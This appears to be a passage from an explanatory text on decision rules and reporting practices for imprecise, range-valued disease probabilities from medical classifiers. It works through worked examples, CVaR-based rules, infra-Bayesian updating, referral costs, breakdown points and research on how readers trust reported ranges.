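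Troffaes sees an advantage in dropping such options. Treating with probability 0.7 and otherwise waiting has an expected loss of 0.14 + 0.3p, which is always 0.01 less than the moderate drug's. Bradley, in *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, replies that this mixture is relevant only if doctors can randomise, in which case it should be listed as an option. He also thinks it reasonable to choose an option that is always close to the best. The moderate drug's expected loss is never more than 0.08 above that of the best option, compared with 0.1 for treating and 0.2 for waiting.

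Minimax regret, the rule that minimises this largest shortfall, would select the drug. However, Bradley shows that its ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available, even when the rule doesn't select the third. Suppose one bet pays 10 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, another pays 8 or 1, and the event's probability is unknown. The rule ranks the first bet above the second. If a third bet paying 4 or 3 is added, the rule ranks the second above the first.

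Worst-case and Hurwicz rules have a different flaw, which is that they use only the ends of the range. For a coin of unknown bias, the expected value of a bet that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads ranges from £0 to £1. A bet that pays £1 only if the next ten tosses all land heads has the same range, so these rules treat the two bets as equal, even though the first is never worse.

Some critics object that a rule that doesn't always pick one option leaves people unable to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that one reason to use ranges is that they can represent options as incomparable. Incomparability also differs from a tie. A slight improvement to one option would break a tie, but here both options would stay open even if the loss from treatment fell from 0.2 to 0.19. When a doctor has to choose anyway, Isaac Levi's rule applies the worst-case criterion to the E-admissible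 options, which means treating this patient.

### Collapsing the range to one number

A doctor could instead replace the range with its midpoint, 0.25, or the point Bench used for Venn–Abers ranges, p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 0.4/1.3, or about 0.31. Both values favour treatment. In the choice between treating and waiting, they are equivalent to Hurwicz weights of 0.5 and about 0.69, so choosing a formula also means choosing how much weight to give the worst case. If the loss from treating were 0.28, the midpoint would favour waiting, but the Venn–Abers point would still favour treatment.

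The Venn–Abers point can be justified using log-loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome. The end of the range with the lower loss is 0.4 if the patient is sick and 0.1 if the patient is healthy. Reporting 0.31 gives a loss log 1.3 higher than the better end in both cases, and any other number gives a larger excess in one of them. This choice limits the forecaster's excess loss, but it takes no account of the cost of treatment.

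Neither formula shows whether learning the exact probability could change the decision. It could if the range is 0.1 to 0.4. A range of 0.24 to 0.26 has the same midpoint, 0.25, but treatment is better under every probability in it, so the decision would stay the same. Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes proposed keeping a set of probabilities for reasoning and reducing it to a single probability only when a decision is due. Bradley objects that this averages away the severe uncertainty just when it matters.

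### Guarding against bad luck as well as ignorance

Gamma-maximin protects against uncertainty about the probability, but it still averages over outcomes. If the doctor knew that p was 0.1, they would wait under this rule, although one patient in ten would suffer the full loss. Löhr and colleagues also protect against such outcomes by using conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst fraction τ of cases. If 10% of waiting patients are sick and τ is 0.2, half of the worst fifth lose 1 and half lose nothing, so the CVaR is 0.5. Treating everyone has a CVaR of only 0.2.

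Their rule combines CVaR with a credal set. It counts only the part of each loss above a threshold v, and chooses the option with the smallest value of:

highest expected value of max(loss − v, 0) over the credal set

With v = 0.15, treating has an excess of 0.05. Waiting has an excess of 0.85 if the patient is sick, so its highest expected excess is 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34, and the rule selects treatment. It would also select treatment if the doctor knew that p was 0.1, because the expected excess of waiting would be 0.085, which is still above 0.05. To set v, the researchers try 100 values on held-out cases and keep the one that minimises v plus the average excess divided by τ. At τ = 1 the rule becomes Gamma-maximin, and with a single distribution it minimises ordinary CVaR.

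Löhr and colleagues tested the rule on PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images, using their own credal sets, which widen when few training cases resemble the new one. The decision was which probabilities to report, and the loss was log-loss. They compared methods by the average of the worst 1%, 5% and 20% of losses, on clean images and at five levels of corruption. Their method matched or beat both the same rule applied to the credal wrapper's sets and two methods that train networks to reduce the worst losses. Its mean loss was slightly higher under mild corruption and lower under severe corruption.

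A low CVaR doesn't by itself make predictions useful. Widening the credal sets moved the predictions towards equal probabilities for every class. These predictions did well on CVaR but had a much higher mean loss. The advantage under severe corruption also grew less when measured with the Brier score, which limits the penalty for a confident mistake.

### The driving task

In a simulated driving task, a car could take a short road or a long detour. The short road passed through three hazardous cells, each with a 10% chance of a crash, so about 27% of drives on it crashed (1 − 0.9³). Its expected reward was still higher, at 20.4 compared with a certain 14 for the detour. The planner had to choose a route from past records, with between 1 and 50 observations of each hazardous cell.

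Löhr and colleagues compared three agents. The first maximised expected reward using the observed crash rates and crashed in about 27% of drives. The second applied the CVaR rule to the same crash rates. It drove into the hazard when it had few observations, because a cell with no recorded crashes had an estimated risk of zero. The third applied the rule to credal sets and never crashed, however much or little data it had. Its upper probability of a crash was 0.85 after one observation without a crash, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

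The second and third agents had the same attitude to risk, so comparing them isolates the benefit of the credal sets. But the third gave up 6.4 points of expected reward on every drive, even when the risk was well established. It also had a familiar alternative, with 1,000 observations of every safe cell. Löhr and colleagues note that the detour has the better worst case only if those cells have been observed often enough. A hospital facing an unfamiliar patient may have no well-observed alternative. The task also didn't test a change of environment.

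### When caution costs too much

With a vacuous range, Gamma-maximin leads to treating the patient whenever treatment carries a loss below 1, even 0.99. Löhr and colleagues' simulated triage task shows how much loss this can cause. Sending home a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, carried a loss of 20, while admitting a healthy patient to intensive care carried a loss of 8. Some septic patients looked healthy, and one unusual group of them was almost absent from the training data.

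Compared with minimising expected cost, their method lowered the CVaR from 10.2 to 6.7 and raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to a single estimate or to the credal wrapper's sets also lowered the CVaR, but it roughly tripled the mean cost because it sent nearly every patient to intensive care. With 30 training cases from the unusual group instead of 6, the credal wrapper had a slightly lower CVaR than their method, 6.36 against 6.49. How much a cautious rule raises the mean cost therefore depends heavily on whether the ranges are wide for the right patients.

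### Avoiding information and reversing plans

Worst-case rules can also make free information harmful. Suppose a patient has a disease probability of exactly 0.15, so the doctor would wait, with an expected loss of 0.15. Hospital B offers a free scan with a reliability between 0.4 and 0.9. A positive result changes the probability to a range of 0.11 to 0.61, and a negative one to 0.02 to 0.21. Both upper probabilities are above 0.2, so the doctor will treat the patient whatever the scan shows, with a loss of 0.2. The doctor would therefore accept an extra loss of up to 0.05 to avoid the scan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, work by Bradley and Katie Steele partly rescues Good's theorem on free information.

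A worst-case plan can also reverse without any relevant news. Return to the patient with a range of 0.1 to 0.4, and suppose that they first enter a trial in which a fair coin decides who has an operation. The operation cures the disease at no cost, but costs a healthy patient 1. Patients who don't have it return to the doctor, who plans in advance:

1. Planning to treat has an expected loss of 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5 × 0.2, which is at most 0.55.
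2. Planning to wait has an expected loss of 0.5(1 − p) + 0.5p, which is always 0.5. The doctor therefore plans to wait.
3. The patient returns without the operation. The coin says nothing about the disease, so the range is still 0.1 to 0.4.
4. The worst case is now 0.2 for treating and 0.4 for waiting, so the doctor treats.

Waiting looked better at first because waiting turns out badly if the patient is sick and operating turns out badly if the patient is healthy. These two risks offset each other until the coin toss removes one of them.

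Elga's argument for sharp probabilities uses a similar problem. One bet on a coin of unknown bias loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and a second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case refuses both, although accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. Elga originally argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could forbid refusing both, but acknowledged in an erratum that one does. Bradley and Steele reply that a rule can reasonably permit it. The doctor could also avoid the problem by choosing a whole plan at the start and keeping to it.

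### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, an AI alignment research programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, builds such consistency into its update rule. It addresses agents whose hypotheses don't include the true environment. Guarantees for a standard Bayesian agent usually assume that one of its hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic if the world contains the agent itself and other agents as complex as itself. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents a simplified version of the theory that uses credal sets and a worst-case decision rule.

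The full theory attaches two numbers to each distribution in the set, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call a scale and an offset in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Each observation multiplies the scale by the probability the distribution gave that observation, and adds the expected value of the ruled-out possibilities to the offset.

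For the patient who returns from the trial, each p has a scale of 0.5 and an offset of 0.5(1 − p), which is the expected loss from the operation that didn't happen. Applying both gives the original comparison, 0.55 for treating and 0.5 for waiting, so the doctor keeps to the plan. In the scan example, the best worst-case plan is to wait whatever the result, at a loss of 0.15. With the same update, the doctor keeps to that plan too, and so has no reason to pay to avoid the scan.

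This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it means the doctor leaves the returning patient untreated because of harm that an operation might have done but no longer can. Someone responsible for the patient's present health could reasonably prefer to change the plan.

The update doesn't remove excessive caution either. Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian agent for simple repeated choices. In one test, it chose between two options with reward probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 option could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's catastrophe rate was 4%, compared with 65% for a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1%. A Bayesian agent that used the correct 99% did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median shortfall from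 the best policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian agent.

The 65% figure depends on an extreme mistake. The reported losses imply that the trapped option loses about 10 per turn in expected catastrophes, against an expected gain of 0.4. A Bayesian agent that knew which option was better would therefore avoid the trapped option if it gave risky worlds a probability above roughly 4%.

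### Abstaining and deferring to a person

A model can also withhold its prediction or refer the patient to a specialist. If the patient then goes untreated, abstaining is the same as waiting, with expected loss p. If a specialist takes over, the loss includes the specialist's time, any delay and the specialist's mistakes.

Suppose that a referral costs c, and that the specialist always recognises the disease and treats only sick patients. The expected loss is then c + 0.2p. For the range from 0.1 to 0.4, the best choice depends on c:

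| Cost of referral | Expected loss | Worst-case choice | E-admissible choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07 to 0.13 | Refer | Refer |
| 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.18 | Refer | Refer, wait |
| 0.14 | 0.16 to 0.22 | Treat | Refer, wait, treat |
| 0.18 | 0.20 to 0.26 | Treat | Wait, treat |

Referral settles the choice without narrowing the range when its own loss, c, is small, but the specialist's accuracy also matters. If the specialist misses one in ten sick patients, the expected loss becomes c + 0.28p. When c is 0.10, the highest expected loss is 0.212, and the worst-case choice changes from referral to treatment.

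A wide range alone is a poor reason to refer a patient to a specialist. If the specialist is always right and referral itself adds a loss of 0.10, a patient with a range of 0.6 to 0.9 should be treated immediately, because the expected loss for referral is 0.22 to 0.28, higher than for treatment. A patient with a range of only 0.19 to 0.21 should see the specialist, because the expected loss is about 0.14 for referral and about 0.2 for either treating or waiting. If the specialist has time for only some patients, the hospital should rank them by how much referral would reduce expected loss, which can put a patient with a narrow range first.

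## How should a wide or badly behaved range be reported?

A doctor who receives a range of 0.1 to 0.4 usually hasn't seen how the hospital calculated it. The same range could come from ten networks that disagree, an assumed limit on how much hospital B differs from A, or a few confirmed diagnoses at B. Whoever reports the range therefore has to say which kinds of uncertainty it covers.

A confidence interval based on one hospital's records usually covers only the uncertainty due to sampling. In an ovarian cancer study, *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), researchers trained 59,400 models and used them to estimate the risks of the same 100 patients. Larger training samples considerably reduced the sampling uncertainty, but the estimates still varied widely with modelling choices and with differences in measurement and population.

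### What to include

The table lists what a report should contain, with invented entries for the patient at hospital B.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Event and population | Confirmed disease within 30 days, among adults referred to hospital B this year |
| Range and source estimate | 0.1 to 0.4 at B; the classifier's estimate for A is 0.2 |
| Assumed shift | For patients with the same findings, disease and its absence are each between half and twice as common at B as at A |
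| Uncertainty left out | The classifier's 0.2 may be wrong even for A |
| Record on shifted data | At six other hospitals, the disease rate fell inside the range in 45 of 50 patient groups, at an average width of 0.3 |
| Vacuous ranges | 8% of B's patients |
| Effect on the decision | B treats above 0.3, so the range leaves the choice open |
| Evidence that would narrow it | Confirmed diagnoses for 100 similar patients at B |

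The record has to come from shifted data, because good results on source data are weak evidence of performance elsewhere. It should also give coverage and width for the same cases. Suppose a method gives 50 of 100 patient groups a vacuous range and the other 50 a range of width 0.1. If 40 of the narrow ranges contain their group's disease rate, coverage over all the groups is 90%, since a vacuous range always contains the rate. A hospital that leaves the vacuous ranges out of the average width can then report 90% coverage at a width of 0.1, even though the narrow ranges had 80% coverage and half the groups got no information.

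The last item in the table should name specific data, because "more research" could mean more records from A, which wouldn't help. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) gives a medical example in which a change in how patients are classified leads to wide bounds on their risk. Hospitals could collect the missing information when they change the classification, for instance by recording both the old and new categories for the same patients. Until they do, the paper suggests assuming a limit on how much the risks vary, with stronger assumptions giving narrower bounds.

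### The breakdown point

The assumed size of the shift is often the hardest part to defend, so a hospital can report the range for several sizes instead of choosing one. In this example, the classifier's estimate is 0.2, doctors treat above 0.3, and the assumed size is an upper limit on the total-variation distance between A's and B's patients with the same findings.

| Limit on the shift | Range at B | Decision |
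|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Wait |
| 0.05 | 0.15 to 0.25 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.3 | Wait |
| 0.15 | 0.05 to 0.35 | Open |
| 0.2 | 0 to 0.4 | Open |
| 0.8 or more | 0 to 1 | Open |

The conclusion can change once the shift exceeds 0.1. This value is the breakdown point, and for this kind of shift it equals the distance between the estimate and the treatment threshold. Health economists call the same idea threshold analysis, which *Economic Evaluation of Environmental Health Interventions to Support Decision Making* describes as finding the value of an input that would change the decision.

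Doctors who disagree about the size of the shift can still agree on the decision. If one thinks it is at most 0.03 and another at most 0.08, both should wait. The breakdown point also distinguishes patients whose ranges are equally wide. With a limit of 0.1 on the shift, estimates of 0.28 and 0.7 both produce ranges of width 0.2. But for the first patient, the decision to wait breaks down at a shift of 0.02, while for the second, the decision to treat holds for any shift below 0.4.

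Whether a shift of 0.1 is plausible is a matter of judgement, but records from other hospitals can inform it. If A is the hospital with a rate of 0.20 in the earlier example of five hospitals, three of the others have rates within 0.05 of A's, and the fourth differs by 0.40. The decision to wait would therefore hold at those three hospitals but not at the fourth, so B's doctors should find out whether B resembles the fourth.

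Total-variation distance will mean little to most doctors, so the hospital should translate the breakdown point into familiar terms where it can. If B differs from A only in how common the disease is, the decision changes when the prevalence at B exceeds 16% (it is 10% at A). A doctor may well know whether B's prevalence is likely to be that high.

Any error in the source estimate carries over to the breakdown point. If A's records support only a range of 0.15 to 0.25, the breakdown point falls from 0.1 to 0.05. It also depends on the kind of shift, so a report has to include that along with the number.

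Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, propose a related check for sampling uncertainty. They calculate how much of a patient's uncertainty distribution lies on each side of the treatment threshold, and suggest that a split such as 60% to 40% could justify gathering more information. This calculation requires weights on the possible risks, which a range doesn't supply.

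### Three model statements

A moderate range that includes the treatment threshold could come with this statement:

The classifier gives a disease probability of 0.2 for patients like this at hospital A. If disease is between half and twice as common among such patients at hospital B, the probability there is between 0.1 and 0.4. Doctors at B treat when the probability is above 0.3, so this range does not determine whether to treat or wait. Waiting would be right if disease is at most 1.5 times as common among such patients at B as at A. Diagnoses from similar patients at B would narrow the range.

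A misleading version would give only the midpoint:

> Estimated disease probability: 0.25. This is below the treatment threshold.

The midpoint seems to settle a decision that the evidence leaves open. Nothing in the evidence makes 0.25 more probable than 0.35.

For a patient unlike any at A, the statement should say that the classifier has nothing to offer:

> Hospital A's records contain no patients like this one. The disease probability could be anything from 0 to 1, so the classifier provides no guidance. Please use the standard diagnostic tests. About 8% of patients at B receive this message.

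A developer might clip the range to make it look more reasonable:

> Disease probability: between 0.05 and 0.95.

The clipped range rules out a risk of 2% without any evidence. If a further test is worth doing whenever the risk is above 3%, the clipped range appears to justify the test for every such patient. The test may well be sensible, but the reason would be that the risk is unknown.

When a range has grown, the statement should give the old range, the new one and the cause:

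> Last month, the range for similar patients was 0.15 to 0.22, based on four hospitals. A fifth hospital has now reported a rate of 0.60, which widens the range to 0.15 to 0.60. The patient's own findings have not changed. The fifth hospital may see different patients or record the disease differently, and its rate may be partly due to chance. The next step is to check its records.

Averaging the hospitals would hide what happened:

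> The estimated disease probability has risen from 0.19 to 0.27.

This reads as if the patient had become somewhat sicker, and it hides the fact that four hospitals still agree closely while the fifth disagrees with them all. Dropping the fifth hospital without saying so would be just as misleading. If the range had widened for another reason, such as a scan of unknown reliability, the report would need the same three elements but would recommend a different next step.

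### How readers respond to ranges

Experts often worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read about UK unemployment, India's tigers or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a statement that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

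On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The drop for the range was not statistically significant. When the researchers pooled four experiments, the range did reduce trust in the number, about a quarter as much as the sentence did, but it had no clear effect on trust in the source.

In another of the experiments, showing a range alone significantly reduced trust in the number, but showing it with a point estimate did not. This is a reason to print the classifier's 0.2 next to the range. But readers may take 0.2 as the best guess for hospital B, so the report should label it as the estimate for hospital A.

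In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) tested a statistic much closer to an interval-valued probability. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding "(range between 10% and 34%)" lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and did not significantly affect trust in its source. A warning of uncertainty that gave no numbers lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12.

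These results suggest that publishing ranges does little to reduce trust, but there is less evidence that readers understand them. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the unemployment range, participants did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. In a second study by Kerr and colleagues, with 2,309 people in the UK, a forecast of 591 daily deaths seemed no more uncertain with a range of 371 to 1,081 than without one. Some of the trust may therefore have survived because the range had little effect on how uncertain the number seemed. Stating what the width means for the decision can help, as in the first model statement.

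The experiments used national and medical statistics, and none of the ranges was vacuous. A patient reading about their own illness may react differently. Riley and colleagues found that the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their predictions were. One member, whose relative's doctor had estimated a "70% chance of survival", thought that knowing the uncertainty might have changed the relative's treatment. But Riley and colleagues advise against telling every patient by default, because some don't want the information and others find it distressing.

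The same range can matter differently to different people. Suppose two men each have an estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5%, with an interval from 0.1% to 10%. An 85-year-old with other serious illnesses might decide against a biopsy, while a healthy 40-year-old might worry about the 10% and ask for more tests.

### Manski's case against false certainty

The economist Charles Manski argues that researchers should not report more certainty than their assumptions support. In *The lure of incredible certitude* (Manski, 2019), he concludes that overstating certainty in this way has at most limited uses. He recommends first finding out what the data show under weak, credible assumptions, and only then adding stronger ones to see how far the answer narrows.

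Suppose that 10% of people don't respond to an unemployment survey and that 5% of those who do are unemployed. If none of the missing people is unemployed, the overall rate is 4.5%, and if all of them are, it is 14.5%. Statistical agencies usually assume that the missing people resemble the others and publish a single figure. Manski recommends publishing the wide bounds, since their width reflects a real gap in the data. He also sees room for narrower bounds that rest on moderate assumptions.

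He finds the same problem in a breast cancer risk calculator from the US National Cancer Institute, which gives a woman a single probability based on eight characteristics. Clinical guidelines recommended routine screening if her five-year risk was below 1.7% and preventive treatment if it was higher, so a small error could change her care. The research article behind the original model gave confidence intervals of considerably different widths for two example women, but the calculator left such intervals out.

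The main practical objection to reporting a range is that people who have to act can't use one. Manski recalls a fellow economist telling him that clients need a single number, and staff at the US agency that estimates national income have defended single figures by saying that most users prefer them. If readers ignore wide ranges or replace them with their midpoints, publishing them achieves little. Manski replies that the evidence that people in general can't cope with uncertainty is weak, because people differ greatly in how they deal with it. He accepts that a single number simplifies a decision but points out that it can also make the decision worse.

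A more serious objection is that people can use wide ranges as an excuse for inaction. Kerr and colleagues note concerns that political opponents exploit uncertainty to cast doubt on evidence or challenge policies. In a hospital, someone could point to a range of 0.1 to 0.4 and argue for waiting until more is known. But waiting is also a decision, and the patient's risk while waiting could be as high as 0.4. A report can make this harder to overlook by giving the consequences of every option, including waiting. Bench's expected costs serve a similar purpose.

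Manski's argument is strongest when a report gives more than one range. Hospital B could first give the range that needs no assumption about the shift, even if it is vacuous, and then the narrower range under each assumption its doctors find credible. A doctor who needs one number can still choose one and see which assumption it depends on.

### Likelihood words and confidence words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose attention to uncertainty Manski praises, uses separate scales for probability and confidence. Its 2010 guidance for authors defines "likely" as a probability of 66–100%, "about as likely as not" as 33–66% and "unlikely" as 0–33%, with further terms for more extreme probabilities. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and describes how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. This separation resembles Keynes's distinction between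 the balance of evidence and its weight.

The likelihood terms work poorly for hospital B. A range of 0.1 to 0.4 overlaps both "unlikely" and "about as likely as not", and the treatment threshold of 0.3 falls inside "unlikely", so a doctor who reads only that term can't tell whether to treat. The confidence scale is more useful because a hospital could apply it to the shift assumption. For example, it could report low confidence in an assumption based on a single earlier hospital and high confidence in one that has held at forty.

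Words without fixed definitions are riskier. People assign substantially different numbers to the same expression, as *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) notes before testing how 19 language models interpret such terms. Words can also steer a decision. According to Teigen's *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022), "it is possible" draws attention to the event happening, and "it is doubtful" to it not happening. Both could describe a range of 0.1 to 0.4, but "it is possible" makes treatment sound more sensible.

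The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has dealt with officials who want a plain verdict of "safe" or "not safe". *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* states that "safe" implies some acceptable level of certainty, so once decision-makers define that level, scientists can give the verdict without qualification. Hospital B could do the same by agreeing in advance on the treatment threshold and the largest shift it wants to guard against. If the shift limit is 0.1, the patient with an estimate of 0.2 gets a plain "wait", and the range can go in the notes.

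### Displays for many diagnoses

A single bar can show the range for one disease. For three possible diagnoses, a triangle can show the whole credal set as a shaded region. Each corner stands for certainty about one diagnosis, and each point inside stands for one distribution. With more than three diagnoses, a flat drawing can't show every distribution.

Hofman and colleagues propose credal spider plots for these cases. Each class has a spoke that goes from probability 0 at the centre to 1 at the edge. A bar on each spoke runs from the lower to the upper probability, and a dot marks the original model's estimate. In research, a second dot can mark the share of annotators who chose the class. Hospital B would have to leave that dot out, since it doesn't know its patients' true probabilities.

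If the bars for ten diagnoses all include 0.1, the set allows every diagnosis to be equally probable. Short bars around 0.1 indicate that the outcome is hard to predict even though the model's probabilities are precise. If the bars are long and one reaches 1, the set also allows certainty about that diagnosis, which is the pattern of greatest epistemic uncertainty.

Each bar shows one diagnosis separately, so the bars don't show how the diagnoses' probabilities are related. The stored bounds in the earlier pneumonia example had the same problem. When several diagnoses call for the same treatment, the hospital should calculate their combined range from the original models and show it as a separate bar.
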